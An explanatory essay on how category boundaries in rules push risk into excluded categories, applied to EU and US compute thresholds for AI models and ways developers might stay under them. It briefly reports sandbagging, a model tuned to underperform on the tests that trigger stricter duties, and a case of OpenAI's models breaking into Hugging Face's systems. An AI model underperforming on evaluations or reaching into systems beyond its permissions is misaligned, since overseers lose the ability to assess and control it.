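# How category boundaries in AI rules shift risk into the categories they leave out

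## How a line in a rule can move risk

American fuel-economy law sorts new vehicles into passenger cars and light trucks, and sets an easier standard for the trucks. Congress created the programme in the 1970s, after the Arab oil embargoes, when a truck was understood as a vehicle that hauls cargo or drives off road. Light trucks have grown from 19.3 per cent of the market in 1975 to 64.7 per cent now, and most of them are mainly for carrying passengers. These figures come from *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the programme, to redraw the line between the two classes. The agency says the easier standard led carmakers to almost give up station wagons, which count as cars, in favour of minivans and crossovers, which count as trucks.

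The line between car and truck is a category boundary, the line in a rule's definitions that separates what the rule covers from what it does not. Light trucks are the excluded category, the class of products, firms or activities that lies next to the covered one and carries fewer duties or none. Rules on artificial intelligence contain many such lines. Legislators have attached duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, to models that can do many different tasks, and to systems that make decisions without a person. A company whose product falls just outside the class escapes the duties, whether or not the product is safer. Development, use and harm can then move to what the rule does not cover, so the rule may leave the public worse off even if it works perfectly for what it does cover.

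### Goodhart's boundary problem

The economist Charles Goodhart named this mechanism in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). He argued that any regulation that "actually bites" tends to penalise the firms inside it relative to those just outside, so business moves out. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), by Brunnermeier, Crocket, Goodhart and others, explains how this happens. An effective rule stops a bank from doing something it would otherwise choose to do, usually because it is profitable. Returns in the regulated sector therefore fall relative to returns on close substitutes outside it, and customers and capital move to those substitutes. Regulated firms also move business out by opening connected businesses beyond the reach of the rule. Before 2007, commercial banks did this by setting up conduits and structured investment vehicles, which were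 separate entities that kept assets off the banks' own books.

In finance, the boundary that draws money out to unprotected firms during a boom also speeds its return during a bust. A crisis usually hits the unprotected firms first. Their lenders run to protected firms, and the unprotected firms have to sell assets at whatever price they can get.

Rules do not always push risk outside their boundaries. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that some regulation raises the profits of the firms it covers, either because customers trust the product more or because the rule keeps competitors out. This weakens or removes the incentive to move activity outside the rule. They also infer that if regulated firms are not looking for ways round a rule, the rule may be having no effect.

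Brunnermeier and colleagues reject regulating every financial firm alike as incompatible with a market economy, and regulating none as politically and socially intolerable, so supervisors will always have a boundary somewhere. They propose placing it according to the consequences of a firm's failure. A hedge fund so large that its collapse would disrupt a key market would be supervised, but it could escape supervision by shrinking. They expected most funds to do this and welcomed it, since a small fund can fail without much damage. They also observe that activity clusters just below such size ceilings. Economists call this bunching. An unusual number of products or firms just under a threshold suggests that firms aimed for it. The hedge fund rule is meant to cause bunching, but bunching among AI models would be reassuring only if a model just under the line were much less dangerous than one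 just over it.

Two years after the first paper, *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) added a second porous border, the one between states with different laws. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) applies that concern to AI, where governments have to weigh the risk that companies will exploit differences between countries' rules. The two borders often shift activity together, but a category boundary can also do so within a single country.

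### Four ways across the line

Relabelling means describing an unchanged product so that it falls in the excluded category. For example, the existing vehicle regulation counts a vehicle with at least three rows of seats as a truck if the rear seats fold away to leave a flat floor. NHTSA wrote the original version in 1977 with passenger vans in mind that shared a chassis, springs and suspension with cargo vans. The agency says no such vans remain in today's light-duty fleet. A family vehicle with a folding third row still qualifies, and its maker need only report it as a truck.

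Redesign means changing a product just enough to fall in the excluded category. A vehicle can also count as a truck if it is fit for off-road driving, which requires four-wheel drive or a rating above 6,000 pounds, plus high ground clearance. The regulation measures clearance by five dimensions and requires a vehicle to pass on any four. One is the approach angle, roughly the steepest slope a vehicle can meet before its front end touches the ground. This angle decides whether a vehicle can get onto an obstacle at all, and the minimum is 28 degrees. NHTSA looked at the 2024 model-year vehicles that met the clearance requirement by passing on exactly four dimensions, and found that 98.9 per cent of them failed on approach angle. Some had angles as low as 14 degrees, because a low nose cuts drag on the motorway.

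Substitution happens when developers or users switch from a covered product to an excluded one that does the same job. For example, a household might buy a minivan where it would once have bought a station wagon. Nobody has to disguise anything, and the buyer may never have heard of the rule.

Risk can also grow through neglect, without anyone trying to avoid the rule. Attention goes to the covered category, so risk in the excluded one grows unwatched. If a town inspects restaurant kitchens but not market stalls, for example, the stalls might multiply for unrelated reasons, and the town might learn of a problem only after an outbreak of food poisoning. Something similar happened in British banking. By the early 1970s, "fringe banks" outside the framework of controls were financing much of the country's property lending, for reasons that Brunnermeier and colleagues describe as only partly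 regulatory. When the property market collapsed in late 1973, the fringe banks collapsed too, and the Bank of England had to organise a rescue for firms it had not been supervising. Parliament extended the regulatory boundary to all banks in 1979.

Real cases mix these four mechanisms. The banks' use of investment vehicles in 2007 was substitution, but many supervisors seem to have had little idea how much the banks relied on them, which was neglect.

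### The terms that AI rules use to draw lines

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers by working through examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The best-known threshold, in the European Union's AI Act, is 10^25 FLOP.

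A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many different things. The models behind chat assistants, which can draft a letter, debug a program or explain a tax form, are examples. A specialised model serves one field or task, such as designing proteins. Specialised models may need far less compute and still be dangerous within their field, so a rule limited to general-purpose models can miss them, as can a rule limited to models that use large amounts of compute.

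The phrase "frontier model" has two meanings, and people arguing about regulation sometimes switch between them. It ordinarily means one of the most capable models of its time, while in law it usually means a general-purpose model trained with compute above a high threshold. The two groups overlap heavily, but a developer who finds a way to train with less compute may produce one of the most capable models without crossing the legal threshold.

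Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and lets people use the model only through a service the developer controls. A developer builds and releases a model or system, and a deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses that system in its own work. The AI Act uses the word "provider" for roughly the developer, and places the largest share of duties on providers. It also distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the finished product and may contain one or more models.

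### Escaping the duties of the EU AI Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the fullest catalogue of possible ways to escape duties under the AI Act. It covers "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, meaning conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It includes a manoeuvre only if it is lawful, runs against the intent of the Act and makes economic sense. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add as much as 17 per cent to development costs, while fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. A firm therefore has good reason to reduce its duties without breaking the law outright.

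Yew and colleagues sort the manoeuvres by where the product ends up, beginning with those that take it out of the Act's scope altogether. The Act defines an AI system partly by its running on machines and having some autonomy, and its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) exclude simple traditional software and systems that follow rules written entirely by people. A firm might wrap a model in rule-based software and argue that the whole is conventional software, or put a human reviewer between the model and the outcome. It might also run the model outside Europe and send in only the decision of a person who had read the model's output. The drafters foresaw some of this, and a recital extends the Act to foreign firms whose output is intended for use in the Union, but Yew and colleagues think that involving a person leaves it unclear whether the output is the model's or the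 person's. As a precedent, they cite seed producers who, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that were not technically genetically modified.

A firm can also stay within scope but use an exemption. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and waives some duties for models under free and open-source licences. A company could structure commercial work as research, and there is a fair chance that the results would later end up in its products. Or it could release a model under an open licence but withhold the documentation, or release one that hardly anyone could afford to run. Japan similarly used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

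The remaining manoeuvres keep the product inside the Act but move it to a lighter category. Teaching software counts as high-risk, and high-risk systems carry heavier duties than even the most strictly regulated general-purpose models, so a firm has an incentive to present a teaching product as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools. A developer might keep a model below the compute threshold by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), or report only the tests where the model looks unimpressive. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so it might change the system's behaviour by rewriting its instructions instead of training it further, even where the effect is the same.

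The catalogue's entries fit easily into the four routes. Selling the school product as a general model is relabelling, and distillation is redesign. Either could move a product into a category with lighter rules. None of the entries is neglect, because each assumes a firm that is trying to get out of a category.

Yew and colleagues present the manoeuvres as hypotheses, and report "little documentation" of them in practice so far because the Act is new. Their precedents from seeds and whaling show that people have used such openings elsewhere, which makes the predictions reasonable. Not every manoeuvre will succeed. Courts have yet to interpret the Act, and judges elsewhere have resisted similar arguments. When Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the processing took place on remote servers, a federal court declined to dismiss the case, pointing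 out that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

A chip smuggler, or a company that files false figures about its training compute, breaches a rule that covers its conduct, whereas lawful avoidance uses a gap in the rule's definitions. Breach calls for inspection and penalties, but avoidance will continue under the strictest enforcement until someone rewrites the definition. The border between the two is not always sharp. Yew and colleagues' taxonomy includes "sandbagging", in which a developer tunes a model to do badly on the tests that would put it in the stricter class. They compare it to the software Volkswagen installed to lower its cars' emissions during testing. That software was illegal, so if the comparison holds, sandbagging is a breach.

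### When a shift outweighs the rule's benefit

Movement into the excluded category does not by itself show that a rule has failed. Suppose a product causes 10 units of harm per use, and a rule cuts this to 4. A share s of uses then moves to an excluded product that causes 12. Average harm per use becomes

4(1 − s) + 12s = 4 + 8s

This average stays below the original 10 as long as s is below 75 per cent. It is 6 if a quarter of uses move and 8 if half move. So even if half the market moved to an unregulated and more dangerous product, people would still be better off than with no rule.

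In general, let h₀ be harm per use before the rule, hᵣ the harm of the covered product under the rule, and hₓ the harm of the excluded product. The average after the rule is hᵣ(1 − s) + hₓs. Setting this below h₀ and solving for s gives the condition for the rule to reduce harm:

s < (h₀ − hᵣ) / (hₓ − hᵣ)

The condition can be met only if the excluded product is more harmful than the covered one was before the rule. If hₓ is no greater than h₀, the right-hand side is at least 1, so switching can reduce the rule's benefit but cannot make things worse than they were. If the excluded product is much more harmful, less switching is needed. With hₓ at 40 and the other numbers as before, the rule does net harm once more than a sixth of uses have moved. A weak rule also has little margin. One that cuts harm only from 10 to 9, with an excluded product at 12, does net harm once more than a third of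 uses have moved. A strict rule can withstand more switching, but it probably also causes more, because it gives people more reason to leave the covered product. Rule-makers who tighten the duties therefore cannot assume that s will stay the same.

The formula leaves out growth in total use, which may occur if the excluded product is cheaper or easier to get. If total use grows by a fraction g, total harm in the worked example is proportional to (1 + g)(4 + 8s). With half of uses moved, the average is 8, and 25 per cent growth in use returns total harm to its original level. Risk also varies between uses. If the people who switch are the ones whose uses were most dangerous to begin with, a single figure of 12 for the excluded product will be too low.

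Whether a shift in risk counts as a success also depends on whose harm the regulator counts. According to Brunnermeier and colleagues, British bank regulators were relieved when foreign banks, rather than British ones, financed Canary Wharf, the large London office development. The lending had moved outside their boundary, which was a success for regulators whose task was to keep British banks from overstretching themselves.

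### Four questions to ask of any boundary

Each case raises four questions: did activity move into the excluded category, did the rule cause the move, did total harm rise, and how did the rule-maker respond? In many cases we know only that activity moved, which proves much less than people tend to suppose.

The second question is the hardest. Activity may have moved because the excluded product became cheaper or better, or because tastes changed, and nobody can observe the same years without the rule. Light trucks show the difficulty, since the answer to the first question is not in dispute for them. NHTSA writes that several factors likely contributed to the trucks' rise, including its own classification criteria, and notes that buyers came to prefer taller vehicles. The line between cars and light trucks dates from 1977, but market shares showed no clear trend from year to year until the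 agency's 2010 and 2012 rulemakings, after which the trucks' share rose steadily and steeply. An unchanged line cannot by itself explain that shift, though tighter standards for cars would have increased the benefit of having a vehicle classified as a truck. NHTSA also has a stake in this account, because the same proposal would relax the fuel standards on the grounds that the old ones had distorted the market.

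Evidence from the products is more persuasive than the market share. A vehicle that passes four off-road tests and fails the one that would increase fuel use appears to have been designed with the regulation in mind, although a taste for tall vehicles would have led to some of the ground clearance anyway. Other evidence that a rule caused a shift includes products bunching just under a threshold, a shift that begins as the rule takes effect, and a comparison with places that never adopted the rule. Each kind of evidence can mislead, so a case that rests on only one should leave some doubt.

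NHTSA considered changing its definitions in 2010 and again in 2012, and decided both times to wait and see. The 2025 proposal would require off-road vehicles to pass every clearance test from the 2028 model year, and would drop axle clearance from the tests while keeping approach angle. It would also replace the provision on folding seats with a measure of how much a vehicle can carry and tow. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), the final rule that the agency's administrator signed on 25 September 2026, amends the classification nearly fifty years after the agency first set it. The rule also resets the standards, which under the proposal would rise by no more than half a per cent a year. The proposal would count more vehicles as cars and make the standard for cars easier to meet.

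## Training-compute thresholds in the EU and the United States

A regulator applying a compute threshold needs only one measurement, the number of operations used to train the model, whereas classifying a vehicle as a truck requires measuring its clearances. The European Union uses two compute thresholds, and California, New York and Illinois all use a third.

### What starts at each line

The lower European threshold is 10^23 FLOP, which the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and the AI Act defines general-purpose models without giving a figure. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on a law blog, a smaller variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did.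 A model below the threshold may qualify and a model above it may not, according to the same summary, depending on whether it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines leave undefined. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though some open models are exempt from some of these duties.

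The Act sets the higher European threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. In addition to the ordinary duties, the model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do.

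The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the amended text. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those the threshold captures, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption but may still become subject to the duties.

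California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the EU's. Under California's law, which took effect in January 2026, every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold. This adds a second category boundary within the first, based on the company rather than the model.

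Summaries of New York's law disagree about whether a model must also have cost more than $100 million in compute. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 contained that condition. Amendments then rewrote the law to follow California's, replacing the cost condition with the $500 million revenue test, so summaries that still mention $100 million appear to describe the superseded text. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the cost of a 10^26 run at around $100 million. As computing gets cheaper each year, a cost condition would exempt more models that exceed the compute threshold.

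The United States has no federal threshold in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore be subject to the strictest European duties for models but none of the American ones.

Nobody could enforce the European duties until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers took effect. A fine can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

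### How a capable model can stay below a line

Compute thresholds rest on scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance improves predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. If compute predicts ability, and ability predicts danger, a regulator can count operations instead of testing for danger. Pistillo and Villalobos identify four techniques that break the first link by raising ability without raising the compute that the law counts. Suppose a developer wants a model that would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch, five times the EU threshold and half the American one.

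The simplest way to stay below a compute threshold is to split the training. Developers usually train a language model in two stages, a long pre-training stage that gives it general abilities and a much shorter fine-tuning stage that adapts it to particular uses. Both stages use the same basic operations. A developer might pre-train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then "fine-tune" it on general data with another 8 × 10^24. Each run stays below the 10^25 threshold, but together they use 1.6 × 10^25.

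The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which, under a recital, includes compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California's law also counts later fine-tuning. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model already exceeded the bill's compute threshold.

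Counting all fine-tuning would mean tracking many small modifications. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of pre-training, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting it only above 15 per cent of the original compute. They base the figure on a scaling law under which 14.4 per cent more training compute lowers a model's error by 2 per cent, about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from noise. Below that, they reason, fine-tuning adjusts abilities the model already has. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

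Reusing models reduces the compute needed for training instead of dividing it. In distillation, an existing "teacher" model helps train a new, usually smaller "student". Pistillo and Villalobos group this with two techniques for agents that learn by trial and error. In kickstarting, trained agents help train a new one, which may end up better than they are. In reincarnation, a new agent builds on an earlier agent's training. They estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about ten times. At that upper limit, the example model would need only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. It would be just as capable, but its developer would no longer have the duties that come with reaching the threshold.

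But the factor of ten is an upper figure, and the evidence for it is mixed. A kickstarted agent caught up with one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation saved ten to fifteen times the compute when the aim was to match the old agent, but only two to five times when the aim was to beat it. For language models, much of the evidence compares the student's size or compute with the teacher's, even though the student can be weaker. It is fairer to compare the student with an equally good model trained without a teacher, and on that basis Pistillo and Villalobos plot results in which the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute. That saving brings the example model down to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, still twice the EU threshold.

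The teacher may be another company's model or an older model below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, a large model that a developer trains above the threshold and never releases, selling only the small student. In the worked example, the teacher at 5 × 10^25 would stay on the company's servers and the public would see a model at 5 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos note that this strategy depends on whether regulators verify compute reports and check for unreleased models.

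It also depends on whether the law leaves out unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that they may still fall under the AI Act. The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and the company's report confirmed a broader role for an "internal-only research model" than for any other model. If the Act does cover such models, hiding the teacher would be a breach rather than lawful avoidance, and the regulator would have to detect it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission, discuss ways of detecting undeclared training runs, including protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

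Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies for reuse. One would cover any model whose teacher model was above the threshold, however much compute the student itself used. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Both would require the regulator to know how a developer made a model, which is harder to establish than how much compute the developer used.

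Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a small trained model and then trains the enlarged model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect estimates of the compute this saves, ranging from 20 to 76 per cent depending on the technique. Even the largest saving leaves the example model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. The estimates also come from models far smaller than those compute thresholds are meant to cover, and the highest comes from an image model. A developer might combine expansion with distillation, but these experiments do not show that the savings multiply.

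The fourth technique moves computation from training to inference, which is the computation a trained model performs when someone uses it. A developer can improve results by having a model produce many answers and pick the best, or reason at length before answering. A request to a model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP ordinarily takes about 10^11 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per request allows a developer to cut training computation by a factor of about 100. The example model would then need about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Gains in general ability tend to level off at that point, but in mathematics and coding, a further increase in inference computation, to 100,000 to 1 million times the ordinary amount, can replace a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training.

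| Technique | Effect on training compute | The 5 × 10^25 model becomes | Treatment in the EU count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Splits the total across runs | 5 × 10^25 in all | Likely counts in full |
| Model reuse | 60 to 90 per cent less | 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 | Act does not address reuse |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76 per cent less | 4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 | Counts the compute actually used |
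| Heavier computation at use | About 99 per cent less | 5 × 10^23 | Does not count |

By these figures, only using more compute at inference brings the model clearly below the EU threshold. Reuse does so only at the optimistic end of its range. An American developer wouldn't need any of these methods for this model, because it starts below the US threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Ord on computation at use

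The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this fourth route, using more computation at inference, could undo the whole approach of regulating by training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) followed reports that AI companies were getting disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs, and the release of OpenAI's o1, a model that improved when it spent more computation on each problem. By Ord's rule of thumb, each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth about 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would therefore gain 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would still be a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

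The result depends on how much training compute one order of magnitude of inference compute is equivalent to, which ranges from 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude in the studies that Ord draws on. At the low end, the same model performs like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and at the high end like one trained with 10^28, both well over the EU threshold.

Ord argues that the threat is smaller than this arithmetic makes it look. Many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau where extra computation achieves nothing, and it takes research to get past it. An ordinary GPT-4-level model run with 100,000 times the computation might waste most of it. The benefit also varies by task, and is largest where someone can check an answer objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and where a person would need a long time to solve the problem.

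A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for heavier inference on every request. If it uses 100 times as much inference compute per task, the same chips can serve only one per cent as many tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos also suspect that developers may find it too expensive to avoid a training-compute threshold by relying on more inference. A sub-threshold model with heavy inference could therefore be as capable as a covered model but much less widely used, which limits the total harm it can do. Cost is less of an obstacle for someone with one important task, such as an attacker who can afford to spend heavily on finding a flaw in a particular system.

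Performance also now plateaus at higher levels of computation. Ord cites o3, which OpenAI showed improving with up to 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. He suggests that OpenAI's "deep research" product may outperform a system pre-trained on 10^26 FLOP while technically remaining below that figure.

Counting inference compute toward the threshold would change what the rule regulates. A model's training compute is the same whoever uses it, but its inference compute depends on how it is used, so the same model could be above the threshold at one company and below it at another. Ord suggests a possible compromise that would cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, along with those above some lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developers have trained them to make good use of heavy inference. He concedes that this would make the threshold less clear-cut.

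His argument applies less to inference that developers use during training. A company can run an existing model at great expense to produce high-quality examples, and then train a new model on them. The EU recital counts synthetic data generation as training compute, so at least some of this inference would count towards the threshold. Ansari (2026) surveyed the rules in *Beyond Training* and found that the EU and American thresholds do not cover inference after release.

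### Have developers moved?

The number of models above the EU threshold has grown. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 at the end of 2024. The total was about 30 by April 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates the training compute of published models, identified 33 in mid-2025. It could not rule out another 22, though it thought they were probably below the threshold.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast a median of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306 for 2028. They project the world's total AI computing, which they assume grows about fourfold a year, and estimate how much of it will go into training released models. They then divide that amount among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. When applied to 2020 through 2023, the method produced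 ranges that contained every historical count. It relies on a database of notable models, so it probably undercounts a little.

Their median forecast is that 24 models will exceed the American threshold of 10^26 by the end of 2026, and 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected a similar near-term figure of about 30 by the start of 2027, rising to more than 200 by the start of 2030.

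Growth like this shows that the thresholds have not stopped developers from training large models, but the number of models above the line can rise even while some developers stay below it to avoid the rules. Kumar and Manning make no allowance for avoidance, and they note that their forecast would be too high if the rules made covered models less attractive to release. The forecast therefore roughly describes what would happen if the rule did not affect developers' decisions. A total far below it would be a reason to suspect avoidance, but their range for the end of 2026 is 51 to 119 models, so only a very large amount of avoidance would be detectable.

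A cluster of models just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be better evidence, but the data are too imprecise to show one. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often infers it from a model's test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore easily be estimated at anywhere from 3.6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

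Training-compute estimates near the 10^25 threshold do not suggest that developers were avoiding it. Six of Epoch AI's 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, including Mistral Large from France, and a company trying to escape the presumption would be unlikely to train a model just above the threshold. Some models were just below it, including Meta's Llama-3 70B, but Meta trained a larger model in the same family with 3.8 × 10^25, so it was not staying under the threshold as a policy. However, all of these models date from before the Commission had enforcement powers. If developers began to aim for 9 × 10^24 in the autumn of 2026, the change would take time to appear in any database.

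Companies also release small models for reasons unrelated to the law. Small models are cheaper to run, so distillation makes commercial sense with or without a threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but a distilled model's being under the threshold is little evidence of its maker's motives.

The leading developers disclose so little that it is hard to establish how capable the excluded models have become in 2026. Epoch AI's error on Qwen-2.5 72B does show, however, that a model below the threshold performed like one above it. Epoch AI's method estimates training compute from test scores, so an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 means that the model scored like one trained with about twice its actual compute. There is no sign that Alibaba was trying to avoid the threshold. Epoch AI also found no model from the Chinese company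 DeepSeek that it could confidently place above 10^25, although DeepSeek's R1 was one of the best-known reasoning models of early 2025. Ansari goes further and argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, because so much capability now comes from inference and from the software around a model.

This shift comes more from neglect than from avoidance. As methods improve, a given number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Ord estimates that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year. Models trained below 10^25 FLOP can therefore have the abilities that worried legislators at that threshold, even if no developer thinks about the rule.

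If developers shift to models below a compute threshold, the rule's benefit shrinks. The rule does net harm only if those models are more dangerous than the covered ones would have been without duties, for example because developers dropped safeguards or released weights they would otherwise have kept private. There is no evidence so far that the thresholds have had this effect.

### What developers write about the Act

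*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examines what developers on Hugging Face say about the law. The researchers collected the public repositories created there up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's power to fine began. They searched more than four million repository cards, the pages on which developers describe a model, dataset or application, for the Act's name and number. Two people then read and classified every match. After they removed false matches, many of which came from the code for a language called Arosi, 1,394 cards remained, or about 0.03 per cent of those searched.

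Most of these, 1,129, claim compliance or assign responsibility for it. Nine claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply, some for reasons unrelated to thresholds. One owner, for instance, explains that no authority yet exists that could certify the repository. Another writes that a model is not general-purpose because it used less than 10^23 FLOP, and describes that number as the Act's own threshold. The number is the Commission's indicative figure, and a model below it can still be general-purpose. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that a model outside the definition may still be subject to duties that arise from how people use it.

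The nine claims in four million cards do not show that hardly anyone is using the boundary to escape the rules, because the study counts only people who mention the law. A company that trims a training run to 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no reason to announce it, and one that distils a small model from a hidden teacher has good reason to keep quiet. Many people on the platform may never have heard of the Act. The developers with most at stake near 10^25 FLOP also tend to keep their best models closed, so those models would not appear in the search. The study does show that people can quickly come to treat a number in non-binding guidance as a hard boundary when the guidance applies to them.

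The search found one clear case of the law changing behaviour. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, wrote that they had withdrawn official support for both, partly in anticipation of the AI Act's requirements. They left the covered category by retiring products rather than by moving to an excluded category.

### The case for counting operations

Legislators keep choosing compute thresholds, despite the many ways around them, mainly because of timing. A developer has to reserve chips and money long before a large training run, so it knows early on roughly how much compute the run will use, whereas tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is a model to test. A recital of the AI Act cites this early knowledge of compute to explain why the duty to notify can begin before training ends. Erben and colleagues propose moving the notification earlier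 still, to when a developer commits resources to pre-training.

Training compute is also relatively easy to check. Erben and colleagues describe two ways of estimating it, from the hardware and from the number of parameters, and a regulator can compare the two. Unusual architectures make this harder and require standard methods. Because compute correlates with capability across a wide range of models, a regulator can set aside the great majority of developers without examining them.

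Critics accept most of this but object to what happens near the threshold. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, argues that the threshold rewards providers for getting under it whether or not their models become less dangerous. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he questioned whether the law should be based on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed the law that set California's threshold at 10^26.

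Compute is probably most useful as a first filter. A threshold on test results would be closer to what legislators care about, but a developer can tune a model to do badly on a test, while the electricity and chips used in a very large training run are harder to hide. Pistillo and Villalobos support compute thresholds and treat the loopholes in them as problems to fix. Ansari similarly treats training compute as a way to decide which models deserve attention, with separate rules for what happens after release. The EU rules already work somewhat like this, because a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The US state laws add a revenue test, which applies the heavier duties to fewer developers but does not cover capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

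### Raising the line, or reaching below it

The growth that makes a fixed threshold too high for efficient models also makes it too low for ordinary ones. The largest training runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a threshold set to cover a handful of models in 2023 covers dozens a few years later. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. If Kumar and Manning's median is right, about two models exceed the threshold for each staff member.

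France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. It planned to brief governments that September.

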